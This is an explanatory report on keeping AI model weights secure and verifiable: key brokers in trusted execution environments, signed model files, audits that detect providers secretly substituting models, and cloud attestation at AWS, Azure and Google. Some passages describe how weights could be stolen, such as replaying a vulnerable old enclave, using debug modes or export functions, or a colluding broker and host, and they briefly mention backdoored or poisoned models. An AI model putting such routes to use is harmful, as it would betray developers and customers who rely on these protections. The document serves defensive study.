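The subjects are the ones Siddique lists, in the same order, though neither account explicitly matches them to the levels. If the matching here is right, only a dozen test cases deal with what happens after a machine has the key. Siddique calls the run a self-test, not an independent certification. The processor evidence leads back to invented root certificates rather than Intel's or AMD's, and the test cases skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence.

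The hardware runs are more relevant to a developer with real weights to protect. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel confidential-computing servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. A developer would have to repeat the test on the machines it plans to use. OPAQUE also says two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Identical builds help outsiders check that the published program matches its source code.

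### Renewal and withdrawal

Once a machine has loaded the weights, it can run the model without contacting the broker again. The Weight Custody Manifest therefore requires the serving software to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If the software fails to renew in time, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. The host could remove this rule only by changing the software, and the changed version wouldn't qualify for a key.

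If the renewal interval is T and the developer withdraws permission at a random moment, the machine can continue for T/2 on average and T at most. With daily renewal, the average is 12 hours. A shorter interval lets the developer stop the machine sooner but makes the bank more dependent on the broker, because any broker outage longer than T stops every machine.

The serving software also needs to know how much time has passed. A host that supplies the machine's clock could slow it to postpone renewal, which is presumably why Siddique tells deployers to find a suitable time source. Siddique also warns that a program changing its status to "lapsed" doesn't prove that a production machine has wiped its memory. Even after the key is wiped, the decrypted weights stay in the GPU's memory until the software erases them or the machine shuts down.

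Developers also have to withdraw approval from old software. Suppose last year's serving software has a flaw that lets an attacker take it over, and a new version replaces it. A dishonest host can keep a copy of the old version and start it on a genuine machine. If the old version's measurement is still on the broker's list, the broker sends it the key, and the host can use the flaw to read the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" and advise removing the old version's access as soon as it goes out of use.

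Withdrawing permission doesn't remove the encrypted files from the host's disks. Someone could keep them for years, hoping to steal the key later or break the encryption with a better computer. Encrypting the model again under a new key doesn't protect copies made under the old one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend limiting how many copies share a key.

For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the key service disconnected except when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. This gives an intruder less time to attack the service, but it is hard to combine with frequent renewal, which requires the broker to be available on schedule.

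### How the three designs compare

The Weight Custody Manifest is mainly a format for agreeing on a policy, while NVIDIA describes a whole system and the companies' roles in it. A signed manifest could serve as the policy for an NVIDIA-style broker. OPAQUE is one of NVIDIA's listed partners.

In NVIDIA's reference architecture, a "key-release authority" is responsible for the reference values, the release policy and the audit of releases. By default, this authority has no administrative access to the host's machines, so the party with the key is separate from the party with the encrypted files. The company that supplies the confidential computing software shouldn't have the keys either, unless it explicitly runs a trusted key-release service. But NVIDIA says its architecture doesn't protect against a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service. The separation therefore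 works only if the developer can find a trustworthy authority.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if someone other than the developer controls the key service, and only software policies protect it, that party can decrypt the weights once it obtains the encrypted files. They call this placement "assurance-breaking".

They also apply a stricter standard from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, to models whose theft would be especially dangerous. The standard requires protected hardware that resists physical attacks, an encryption key generated and stored inside that hardware, and audited, signed software. NVIDIA's architecture isn't designed to resist physical attacks, so it would need further protection to meet this standard.

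### Who runs the key broker

In the earlier example, the bank's encrypted model files are on the host's storage. We assume for now that the hardware is sound and the approved software doesn't leak. The host can always refuse service, whoever runs the broker.

| Broker's operator | Who could obtain the key | Who could swap the weights | Who could refuse service | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
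| Developer | The developer, which already has the weights | The developer | The developer or the host | The bank would notice an outage, but would miss a swap unless it could compare hashes. |
| Customer | The bank | The bank | The bank or the host | The developer would probably notice neither a stolen key nor a swap. |
| Host | The host | The host | The host | The bank would notice an outage. Nobody outside the host need notice a stolen key or a swap. |
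| Third party | The third party, which would also need the encrypted files to read the weights | The third party and the host together | The third party or the host | The bank would notice an outage. The developer might never learn of a secret release. |

The model can be swapped because the broker chooses which key to send. The broker can send a new key, k′, while whoever controls the storage supplies a different model, W′, encrypted with that key as Enc(k′, W′). Serving software that runs whatever it can decrypt would load W′, and the software's measurement would stay the same.

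To prevent this, the developer can build its public key into the serving software, which then checks the developer's signature on the weights before loading them. Anyone else could then substitute only an older model that the developer had signed. Checking the weights against a hash would stop that too, if the software knows which version is current. The Weight Custody Manifest has an optional link to OpenSSF's signatures that could help with this.

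Having **the developer** run the key service protects the weights best, since the developer learns nothing new from the key. It also avoids a weakness of cloud key services, where an intruder who takes over the developer's account can edit the release policy. But the developer has to build a secure key service, correctly check evidence from several kinds of chip, and keep the service reachable from outside.

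The bank faces more risk, because the developer already controls the serving code and the approved measurements in the Kubernetes version of NVIDIA's architecture. A developer that also runs the broker could approve a new build that copies the bank's records. If it is both builder and custodian, it provides both signatures on the manifest. The bank can protect itself by checking the machine's evidence before sending any data and by refusing builds that nobody it trusts has examined.

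The developer could also stop renewing the bank's authorisation during a dispute over price. The bank would notice the outage but might not know whether its machine had failed a check. A signed refusal that gave a reason, such as an unlisted measurement, would let the bank check that reason against its own copy of the evidence.

**The customer.** If the bank runs an ordinary broker, it can copy the key, decrypt the files and keep the weights. The developer would have no evidence of this unless the model turned up elsewhere. The developer also can't withdraw the model, because the bank can keep renewing its own authorisation after the licence ends. Swapping the weights would mostly deceive the bank itself, but could also mislead a regulator that had approved a particular model.

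A cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient way to manage the keys, and some of these services have built-in support for releasing keys to attested machines. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the provider has physical and network access to the service and could bypass the release policy. The provider also stores the encrypted weights, so it has everything it needs to read them. If the developer's only record of key releases is a log that the provider writes, the provider can leave out a release to itself.

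An outside intruder may be easier to catch. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a thief takes over the developer's administrator account at Amazon, finds the encrypted weights and the key that protects them, and grants themselves permission to decrypt the weights. If the host is honest, its log could record the permission change and the use of the key, and the developer might notice if it reads the log.

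When the broker is an independent third party, it has the key while the host has the files, so neither can read the weights alone. How much this helps depends on how well the host guards the files. Developers may store them less securely because they are encrypted, and a broker that got a copy could decrypt it unnoticed. If the broker and the host colluded, they could also swap the weights without alerting the bank.

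In this arrangement, NVIDIA's key-release authority would audit its own releases. The developer could ask for the evidence behind each release and compare it with a list of licensed machines, but a dishonest authority could omit the release it wanted to hide. A government could also order the authority to release a key secretly. If the authority went out of business, the bank could be left without a working model. Requiring several parties to approve each release would reduce the risk of secret releases.

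These answers change if the broker itself runs in a trusted execution environment. Confidential AI uses this design for a model licensed to a customer. The developer gives the key and the policy to a broker inside a confidential virtual machine. If the developer checks the broker's evidence first, the bank or the host can operate the machine, and can still switch it off, but cannot read the key.

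Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a similar broker, but warn that some protected environments have no permanent storage and cannot recreate a secret after a restart. Keeping the key in the memory of a machine that never shuts down is possible but complicated. If the broker instead saves its state on the host's disk, the host might restore a copy from before the developer withdrew permission, unless the broker can recognise stale data.

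### Approved software that exports the weights

Suppose the approved serving software can save the model to disk. A developer might include this function so that the bank can keep a version it has trained further on its own records. The software's measurement is on the list, both signatures on the manifest are valid, and the broker seals the key to the right machine. But if the host can call the function and the function writes the file unencrypted, the host gets the weights.

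Even a developer that runs the broker could find nothing wrong in its logs. The next attestation would look the same as the last, because using one of the software's functions doesn't change its measurement. Someone watching the network might notice the transfer, since a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte and would take about 28 hours to copy at 10 megabytes per second. But the party best placed to notice is the host, which runs the network and is itself stealing the weights.

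A debugging mode can have the same effect. If the broker releases keys to machines running in that mode, the host can inspect the program while the decrypted weights are in memory. The policy should reject debugging modes as well as unlisted measurements. It should also allow exports only if they are encrypted with a key the host doesn't have.

Someone has to read the code to find an export function, and the party that compiles the code could still add one afterwards. If the developer builds the software, the host and the bank can't be sure it doesn't reveal the bank's data, and if the host builds it, the developer can't be sure it doesn't reveal the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the other parties repeat the build and compare the results. This works only if every stage of the build is reproducible, including packaging the program for the protected environment. Where this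 isn't possible, specialists can compare the finished program with its source code, or the parties can use a program that an outside organisation has built and checked.

The same serving software can load many models, so it may not need frequent changes, and one careful review could remain useful for some time. The software shouldn't contain any secrets, so the parties can let everyone concerned inspect the code. The review also has to cover the libraries the software uses, since they have the same access to the weights and one of them could contain an export function or a flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest starting from an empty software image and adding only the libraries needed to run the model.

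## Hosting a model in the cloud compared with sharing its files

Suppose a bank wants to use a developer's model. The developer can publish the files for the bank to download, or a host can run the model and send the bank the answers. The host can use ordinary servers or a trusted execution environment. The weights may be identical in all three cases, but the cases differ greatly in what the bank and the developer can check and control.

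### A signed file

The bank can't tell by looking at billions of weights whether someone has tampered with them. Google (2025) warns that an attacker could slightly change a model's behaviour, add a back door that only certain inputs trigger, or hide code in the file that runs when the model loads. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group, describes real cases in the foundation's podcast episode *Signing the Future* (2026). Security researchers have uploaded malicious models under the Llama name to the model hub Hugging Face, to show that users can't rely on a name. Interns have also sabotaged other interns' training runs by corrupting the saved weights.

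A signed list of the files' hashes protects the bank against changes made after the developer signed it. Anyone with the developer's public key can check a copy against the list without asking the developer, so it doesn't matter whether the copy came from the official website or a stranger's hard disk.

OpenSSF Model Signing is a common way of doing this. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature can cover a model's weights, configuration files, datasets and tokenizer (which splits text into pieces for the model). This is useful because an attacker could change a model's answers through the configuration alone. The signature is stored in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage the model. They can sign with an ordinary key, a company certificate or Sigstore, an independent set of signing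 tools that ties each signature to an online identity and records it in a public log.

Publishers have begun to use the format. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has worked with Kaggle, another model hub, to sign models during upload and check them on Kaggle's side. A hub can then show a "verified" badge. A bank can trust the hub's check by relying on the badge, or it can run the check itself. In July 2026 Maruseac still described automatic checking by PyTorch and similar software as a future step, so a user who skips the check may load an altered model without warning.

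The signature also provides no evidence of what happened before signing. In its case for signing, Google assumes that the training infrastructure was sound. If an intruder corrupted the weights during training, the developer would sign the corrupted model and every copy would pass the signature check.

If the bank makes a legitimate change to the model, such as compressing it to run on cheaper machines, the files will no longer match the signed list. OpenSSF's planned second version would bundle further signed statements with a model, for example that it is a compressed version of another model or that it got a certain score on a test. The working group hasn't settled the format. One proposal puts each statement on its own line of a file, but Maruseac points out that someone could delete a line, such as one reporting a poor test score.

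### When the publisher supplies both the file and the hash

A hash gives the bank little protection if it comes from the same place as the file. An intruder who takes over the developer's website can replace both, and the bank will find that they match.

A signature stops this intruder if the signing key is kept somewhere else and the bank obtained the public key by another route. Version 1.1 of the signing software added support for keys on separate security devices, which makes them harder to steal. Getting a trustworthy public key to the bank is more difficult. Sigstore lists weaknesses of traditional signing, including the difficulty of making a public key easy to find while protecting it from tampering.

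None of this restrains the publisher. A developer can prepare a special version for the bank, sign it with the usual key and send the matching hash. If the bank accepts only signatures recorded in the public log, the developer has to leave an entry there for the special version, but someone still has to notice the entry and ask about it. Google therefore seems to overstate the protection when it says the log makes such "split-view" attacks impossible, so that every user gets the same model.

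An intruder who steals the developer's online identity can create log entries too. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) notes that being in the log doesn't make an entry trustworthy, and describes a tool that alerts software publishers to new signatures in their name. Sigstore's *Threat Model* tells users to monitor the use of their identities and check that the log is consistent. As with other kinds of equivocation, the bank can also compare its hash with other customers'.

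### What the developer gives up

Once the bank has the files, it can read and copy every weight, and train the model further. Ansari notes that further training can remove controls built into a model. The retrained model won't match the developer's signature, but it will still run.

A developer that has shared a model's files can publish a corrected version and warn people about the old one, but it can't delete their copies. OpenSSF hopes that signed records of which data went into which model will eventually help organisations find every model affected by a bad dataset. Those records would help a bank that wants to replace a faulty model, but they wouldn't let a developer take a model back from a user who wants to keep it.

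If the bank runs the model on its own machines, the developer can't read the bank's prompts, change the model overnight or cut off access during a dispute.

### An ordinary cloud service

In the second case, the bank sends its prompts to a host, which runs the model on ordinary servers. The host can read the weights and the prompts in memory. It can also replace the model between two requests, or replace it only for the bank. The bank has no file to hash, so it cannot check for a change that way. Because the host writes the logs, it can answer with one model and record the name of another.

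Signing the model's files doesn't prevent this. In a draft submitted to the IETF, Sharif writes that Sigstore signs stored model files but doesn't cover the model's outputs, and that no production system signs each output to tie it to a particular version of the model.

A developer keeps most of the control it would lose by publishing the files if the model is hosted in the cloud, especially if the developer is also the host. Because users never hold a copy, the developer can fix a fault for everyone at once, block a customer who misuses the model, or retire the model. The bank may welcome a security fix, but the developer can also change a model that the bank has spent months testing. If another company hosts the model, the developer must trust that company with the weights.

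*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "model substitution" for a provider secretly serving a different model from the one it advertises. The usual motive would be to save money. A provider could use a smaller model, or a quantised version of the advertised one, which stores each weight with fewer bits and so needs less memory. It might also redirect requests to another model when the advertised one is busy. To avoid detection, a provider could switch models for only some requests, or use the advertised model for likely test questions.

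### Comparing hosted models with the published weights

When a developer has published a model's weights, an auditor can run the model and compare its answers with a host's. Answers vary between runs even when nothing is wrong, so the auditor has to compare many of them statistically.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this by sending the same prompts repeatedly to a service and to the published model. They scored the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both had the same character. They then calculated

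D = (average similarity within the published model's answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same model with the same settings, D should be close to zero. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's version of one model) across nine providers and four Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave significantly different answers from Meta's published weights run at either of two common levels of precision. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from the original as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was.

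All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, while those of Microsoft's Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI all passed. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, though Gao and colleagues say they didn't share the work with any provider before publishing. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed optimisations that change a model's answers. The results are more than two years old, so they are better evidence that providers make undisclosed changes than that any of these companies makes them now.

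A difference between a hosted model's answers and a local copy's doesn't prove that the provider used another model. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to local copies of the same two models, with randomness turned off. The answers never matched exactly, probably because the calculations vary slightly between GPUs and between providers' software.

Similar answers don't prove that the model is genuine either. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the answers of quantised models from those of the originals, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Gao and colleagues' test did better when a large quantised model produced every answer, but it was no better than chance when the quantised model produced only 20% of them.

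Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each word is more sensitive, but the provider has to supply those probabilities. Four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025 supplied none.

### A newer test that allows for honest differences

Honest providers choose different settings, such as how random the answers are, whether to discourage repetition and what standing instructions to give the model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the effects of these settings from the effects of substituting another model. The test needs only the service's answers and a local copy of the claimed model.

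The local copy gives a probability q to each token (a word or part of a word) in an answer. The token's surprisal is s = −log q, so unlikely tokens have a high surprisal. For the whole answer, the researchers calculate

z = Σ(s − h) / √(Σv)

where h is the surprisal that the claimed model would produce on average at that point, and v is its variance. Settings such as randomness tend to shift z for all the answers together. The test therefore adjusts the assumed level of randomness until the z values add up to roughly zero. Answers from a different model often remain unusual after this adjustment. The test counts those with z above 3 and flags the service if there are more than honest settings would explain.

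Mei and colleagues tried the test on mixtures in which another model had written 10% of the answers. The table shows how often an audit of 200 requests detected the substitution. The short answers had up to 30 tokens and were generated with fixed settings, while the long ones had up to 400 tokens and were generated with the provider's default settings.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Detected, short answers | Detected, long answers |
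|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

This is a large improvement on an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, which detected none of the main substitutes on short answers. But the better test can still miss the previous release of the same model, a fairly plausible substitute. When that release came from its developer's own platform, the test caught it in at most 7% of long-answer audits, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. It detected the same release much more often when it came from another provider, so a substitute's settings can matter as much as the model.

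The researchers also ran the test on 26 endpoints they considered honest, and none had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They relied on the providers' declarations and a short check of how the endpoints responded to settings, so they couldn't rule out an undisclosed substitution. The test flagged one provider in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer audits. That provider openly adds its own instructions to the model, which doesn't mean it has changed the weights.

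### Auditing resold access to closed models

The public can't run closed models such as GPT-5 themselves, so auditors compare resellers with the developer's own service. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access in countries where the developer doesn't offer it. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 academic papers.

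The researchers tested eight models on each of three services, or 24 endpoints. They used a tool that asks a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven endpoints matched the wrong model, and three more matched the right one unusually loosely. Two services sold "GPT-5" that looked more like GLM-4-9B, a much cheaper open model. On endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine ones and missed 5% of the substitutions. Those error rates are too low to explain the 11 failures.

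In four of the 11 mismatches, the tool identified a larger or newer model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A seller trying to cut costs would be unlikely to do that, so saving money doesn't explain every case. Some of the mismatches may come from careless routing, or from the tool confusing closely related models.

The tool also matched all three services to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they answered only about 37% of questions on a medical exam correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The services may have changed the settings or the instructions, or the tool may have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues say that a drop in performance isn't enough to identify its cause.

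A substitute can also score nearly as well as the real model on a benchmark. One service's "GPT-4o-mini" appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On a set of difficult science questions, that model scored 43% and the real GPT-4o-mini scored 45%. The gap was obvious only on competition mathematics, where they scored 3% and 14%.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, audited ten commercial gateways, which sell access to several developers' models through one account. They asked 55 questions five times each and used classifiers trained on answers from the developers' own services to identify the model behind each answer. The classifier recognised GPT-5 in 97% of answers from OpenAI's own service. Across the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the figure ranged from 13% to 97%, and it was below 50% for three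 of them.

The same audit found problems besides model identity. A gateway whose GPT-4o answers mostly looked genuine charged $11.09 for usage that should have cost $6.81 at its published prices. Another often forgot facts from earlier in a long conversation, which could mean it switched to a weaker model or silently dropped part of the conversation. Lin and colleagues anonymised the gateways and measured them during a single period, so customers can't use the results to choose a gateway.

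Output tests are therefore good at catching crude substitution by resellers, but poor at determining what a particular host did. They are weaker still when the bank buys directly from the developer of a closed model, because the bank has nothing independent to compare the model's answers with. The bank can compare this month's answers with last month's, but it may not know whether a change came from new weights or new settings. Other customers' tests also can't catch a change that the host makes only for the bank.

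### A cloud service inside a trusted execution environment

In the third case, the host loads the model into a trusted execution environment. The bank can check the chip's signed evidence and encrypt its prompts so that only the approved software can read them. The host still runs the building and the network but no longer sees the prompts or the weights.

The evidence must cover the weights as well as the software, since the same software can run many models. The bank can then compare the hash of the running model with the list that the developer signed in the first case. A quantised version would have a different hash even if its answers looked the same, so the bank no longer has to infer the substitution from text. If the weights are secret, the developer can still publish their hash, which lets customers check that they are all using the same model without learning what it contains.

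Checking the model once doesn't link it to a particular answer. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a signed record for each use, in this case for a public agency that uses a model to help assess grant applications. In simplified form, the record is

R = Sign(sk, H(x) ‖ H(x′) ‖ m ‖ y ‖ t)

where x is the original application, x′ is the cleaned-up text that the model receives, m is the measurement of the model and scoring rules, y is the assessment and t is the time. If an official later changes the score, the signature no longer matches. An appeal board can also check that the agency used the declared model and rules, without seeing the weights.

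The clean-up happens outside the protected environment, so a dishonest agency could remove a strong paragraph before the text reaches the model. The appeal board could detect this from the two hashes only if it could repeat the clean-up and compare the result. Bicakci also says the record can't show whether the assessment was fair or scientifically correct.

A record like the one in Schnabl and colleagues' audit system would let the bank prove which model answered a prompt. If the host used another model, it would have to send a record with the wrong hash or send no record. The bank should keep its own copies, because the host can delete anything it stores. The record should also cover the settings and any standing instructions, because these can change an answer without changing the weights.

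Some risks remain even when the bank trusts the chip maker and checks everything. One is a side-channel attack, in which someone infers secrets from signals such as timing. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, don't address such attacks, but point out that a model can also reveal confidential inputs in its answers. If the bank and a competitor gave data to the same model, the protected memory wouldn't stop the model from repeating the bank's data to the competitor.

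Protection appears to slow a model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 GPU, with and without protection. Protection reduced output by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with a single request. Larger models on many GPUs could behave differently. Cai and colleagues think the main obstacle is persuading providers to offer the service and publish enough for customers to check it.

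The table compares the three cases, assuming that the host and the developer are separate companies, that the developer controls the key in the third case, and that the protected hardware and approved software work as intended.

| Question | Signed file | Ordinary cloud service | Cloud service in a trusted execution environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the weights and prompts? | Every recipient can read the weights. The bank's prompts stay private if it runs the model itself. | The host can read both. | The developer has the weights and the bank has its prompts. The host can read neither. |
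| Who can alter the model? | Anyone can alter their own copy, but only the developer can sign a new version. | The host can, between requests or for one customer. | The developer can, by approving new weights or software. |
| Who would notice? | Any recipient who checks the signature would. | Perhaps nobody would. Customers may detect a crude substitution from the answers. | Any customer who compares the evidence with the expected hash would. |
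| Who can revoke access? | Nobody can recall a copy. | The host can. The developer needs the host's cooperation. | The developer can withhold the key, and the host can switch the machine off. |
| What evidence remains afterwards? | The files, the signed list and any public log entry | The customer's saved answers and the host's own logs | Signed evidence of the model and software, plus a record for each answer if the software produces one |

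## How cloud providers and chip makers assign the roles today

A bank that runs a model in a trusted execution environment wants to check the machine without trusting the host. Whether it can do so depends on who wrote the software inside the virtual machine and whose key signs the evidence. In March 2025, Eisoldt and colleagues compared these arrangements at three leading cloud providers: Amazon's AWS (31% of the market), Microsoft's Azure (20%) and Google Cloud (12%).

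### Five cloud services in 2025

The researchers assumed a hostile cloud provider that controls the hypervisor and the host's operating system. They trusted the chip maker's hardware and firmware completely, and ignored side-channel attacks and the provider's ability to switch a machine off. A service met their standard only if the customer had to trust nobody except the chip maker.

They asked whether a customer can tell its own machine from an impostor, what the evidence measures, and how much of the trusted computing base the customer can verify. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. They didn't count components with closed code as verifiable, because customers could compare their measurements only with the provider's own values.

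None of the five services let the customer check the whole trusted computing base.

| Service | What the customer could check | What the customer had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Azure virtual machine (AMD) | That a genuine AMD chip signed the report | Microsoft's firmware and the layer between the customer's system and the chip |
| Azure containers (AMD) | The chip's signature and a hash of the customer's own rules for its containers | Microsoft's operating system and the program that enforces the rules |
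| AWS virtual machine (AMD) | The chip's signature and the virtual firmware | The operating system, after AWS had modified it |
| Google virtual machine (AMD) | The chip's signature | Google's firmware and the operating system |
| Google virtual machine (Intel) | The chip's signature, and the operating system if the firmware measured it honestly | Google's firmware |

On Azure's virtual machines, the customer's operating system could reach the AMD chip only through a closed-source Microsoft layer called a paravisor. When the machine started, the paravisor requested a report from the chip and stored it in a virtual TPM, a software version of a security chip, which ran inside the paravisor. Customers who later asked for evidence got the stored report. They couldn't add a nonce to it, so they had to trust Microsoft's software not to return a report from an earlier start.

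The virtual TPM could also record what happened after startup and sign those measurements with its own key. The AMD report contained a hash that covered this key, which linked the key to the chip. But a dishonest paravisor could have recorded false measurements and signed them with the same key. Microsoft's verification service, Azure Attestation, accepted a nonce from the customer, but the nonce showed only that the service's token was new. The AMD report behind the token could be weeks old. The service was optional, and its code, like the paravisor's, was closed.

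Azure's container service gave some containers direct access to the chip's reports. The customer wrote rules that listed the permitted container images, commands and settings, and the chip's report included a hash of those rules. A Microsoft program inside a closed operating system enforced the rules, so the customer could confirm that the machine had received the right rules but not that the program enforced them.

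AWS came closest on firmware, because it published the source code. Customers could also request reports directly, with a nonce, and check them with open-source tools. But they couldn't use these reports to verify the operating system. Before launch, a closed-source AWS tool modified the customer's system image, and the customer couldn't export the result to calculate its hash. The report didn't contain that hash either, because the chip measured only the firmware. Customers could turn on secure boot, which lets only signed software start, but the researchers saw no change in the measurement when they turned it on.

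Google also let customers request fresh reports directly, but its firmware was closed on both AMD and Intel machines. On AMD machines, the report covered nothing above the firmware. On Intel machines, extra registers also held measurements of the operating system and its boot options, so Google's Intel service was the only one of the five whose measurements could distinguish one customer's machine from another's. But the firmware recorded those extra measurements, so a customer who couldn't verify the firmware couldn't be sure of them either.

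Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that, strictly speaking, these services are superfluous, because a customer must still trust the cloud provider. That seems too harsh, since memory encryption still protects a customer from other tenants and from a compromised hypervisor. Google's published values would also expose an administrator who secretly replaced the firmware on one server, though not a deliberate change by Google.

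Some customers need protection from the provider itself. Gematik, a German certification body, requires trusted execution environments for electronic patient records. Infrastructure providers must be technically unable to profile users or access the cryptographic keys.

Eisoldt and colleagues suggest several reasons why providers keep so much control. Governments can order providers to disclose data, for example under the US CLOUD Act. Many customers lack the resources to supply their own firmware. And when several banks pool data to detect money laundering, they may worry more about each other than about the cloud provider. The researchers don't present evidence from the providers that any of these reasons explains their designs.

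### What the providers have changed

AWS has since addressed the gap in measuring the operating system. *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes a system image that customers build for attestation. The build produces reference values for all the software and settings in the image. After launch, the customer obtains a signed document with the machine's actual measurements and compares them with the reference values.

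The new evidence comes from NitroTPM, Amazon's virtual TPM. Eisoldt and colleagues had ruled it out in their study because it runs outside the confidential virtual machine and requires trust in the hypervisor. Customers can now check the operating system, but only by trusting Amazon's measurements. AMD's chip, by contrast, signs the report on the firmware.

Customers can compare the measurements themselves or use Amazon's key management service as the verifier. The service permits decryption only if the measurements match the customer's policy, and it encrypts its response with a public key from the signed document. This prevents another machine from obtaining a key by relaying valid evidence. Customers who use the service rely on AWS as host, verifier and key broker.

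The researchers left out Microsoft's virtual machines with Intel's TDX because the machines were still in preview. They became generally available in February 2026, according to *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs* (simranparkhe, 2026). Microsoft has also released the source code of a newer paravisor, OpenHCL. Phoronix's *Microsoft Open-Sources Rust-Written OpenHCL For Running Confidential Intel/AMD VMs* reports that Azure already used OpenHCL at the time of release, while Eisoldt and colleagues found that the services they examined did not. Both could be right, since Azure sells many kinds of virtual machine. Outsiders can look for back doors in the open code, but a customer still has to match the code to the measurement of the paravisor on their own machine.

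Slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, still show Azure's evidence coming through the virtual TPM. Microsoft explains that the chip's report covers the firmware and the paravisor, while the virtual TPM covers the operating system. A customer can send this evidence to an outside verifier, such as Intel's Trust Authority service, but Intel checks the virtual TPM's signature with a key that Microsoft's paravisor created. So an outside verifier can protect the bank from a false verdict by Microsoft, but it can't detect false measurements from the paravisor.

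Azure also uses its own verifier to control keys. When an AMD-based confidential machine starts, Microsoft sends the chip's report to Azure Attestation, which issues a token that releases keys from one of Azure's key stores. Microsoft offers a similar arrangement for confidential machines with NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. Microsoft says it designed this setup to help limit the cloud operator's access to unencrypted customer data, but in the standard version Microsoft is the host, the verifier and the key broker.

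Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* discloses that a virtual TPM managed by Google signs reports on the bootloader and the core of the operating system, while the AMD or Intel hardware signs reports on the hardware and firmware. Google runs a verification service for evidence from the virtual TPM and recommends it to customers "if your trust model allows it". A customer that doesn't want to trust Google can send a nonce directly to the AMD or Intel hardware and check the resulting report with its own verifier. On AMD machines, though, that report still doesn't cover the operating system.

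### Amazon's Nitro system

Amazon, by contrast, both owns the servers in its Nitro system and designs the hardware that protects them. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, a device called the Nitro Controller is the hardware root of trust for the whole server. It manages the firmware on every other component.

AWS customers can use Nitro to create an enclave, an isolated virtual machine with its own processor cores and memory. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* describes how the enclave gets a signed document from the Nitro hypervisor listing up to six measurements. Three cover the enclave's image, its operating system and its applications. The others cover the permissions of the machine that launched the enclave, that machine's identity, and the certificate that signed the image.

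The certificates behind this document lead to an AWS root certificate. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* points out that AWS owns both the attestation key and the infrastructure, so customers have to trust AWS completely. With Intel's older SGX enclaves, customers split their trust between Intel, which owns the attestation key, and the cloud provider.

Customers keep one role, which is to build the enclave's image and calculate its reference values, but AWS supplies some of the files in the image. Trail of Bits compared the ready-made start-up program and the driver on an AWS machine with the versions in AWS's public code repository and with versions it compiled from source. All three copies of each file had different hashes. Harmless differences in how AWS built the files could explain this, but a customer that only hashed the finished image would be vouching for AWS files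 it hadn't examined.

Amazon says nobody at AWS has the means to misuse this position. In *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, presented at a conference in June, Wilson (2026) said there is no mechanism for any person or system to log in to the servers or read a customer's memory. AWS has also written these limits into its service terms, so a breach would have legal consequences if a customer could discover it.

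Amazon's outside evidence includes a review that AWS commissioned from the security company NCC Group. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, found that the design fully supported all seven claims they assessed, including that employees can't log in to the servers, that administrative commands can't reach customer content, and that AWS always logs the use of those commands. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, presents this finding as validation of Amazon's claims.

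For their review, Redford and Kuan interviewed AWS engineers and read design documents, including internal ones they could view only on an AWS system, but did no practical testing. The hypervisor, the Nitro firmware, the Nitro cards and physical security were outside their scope, and they couldn't guarantee that AWS had built the system as designed. Their report is good evidence that AWS didn't plan a way in for its administrators, but it can't show what code the servers run today.

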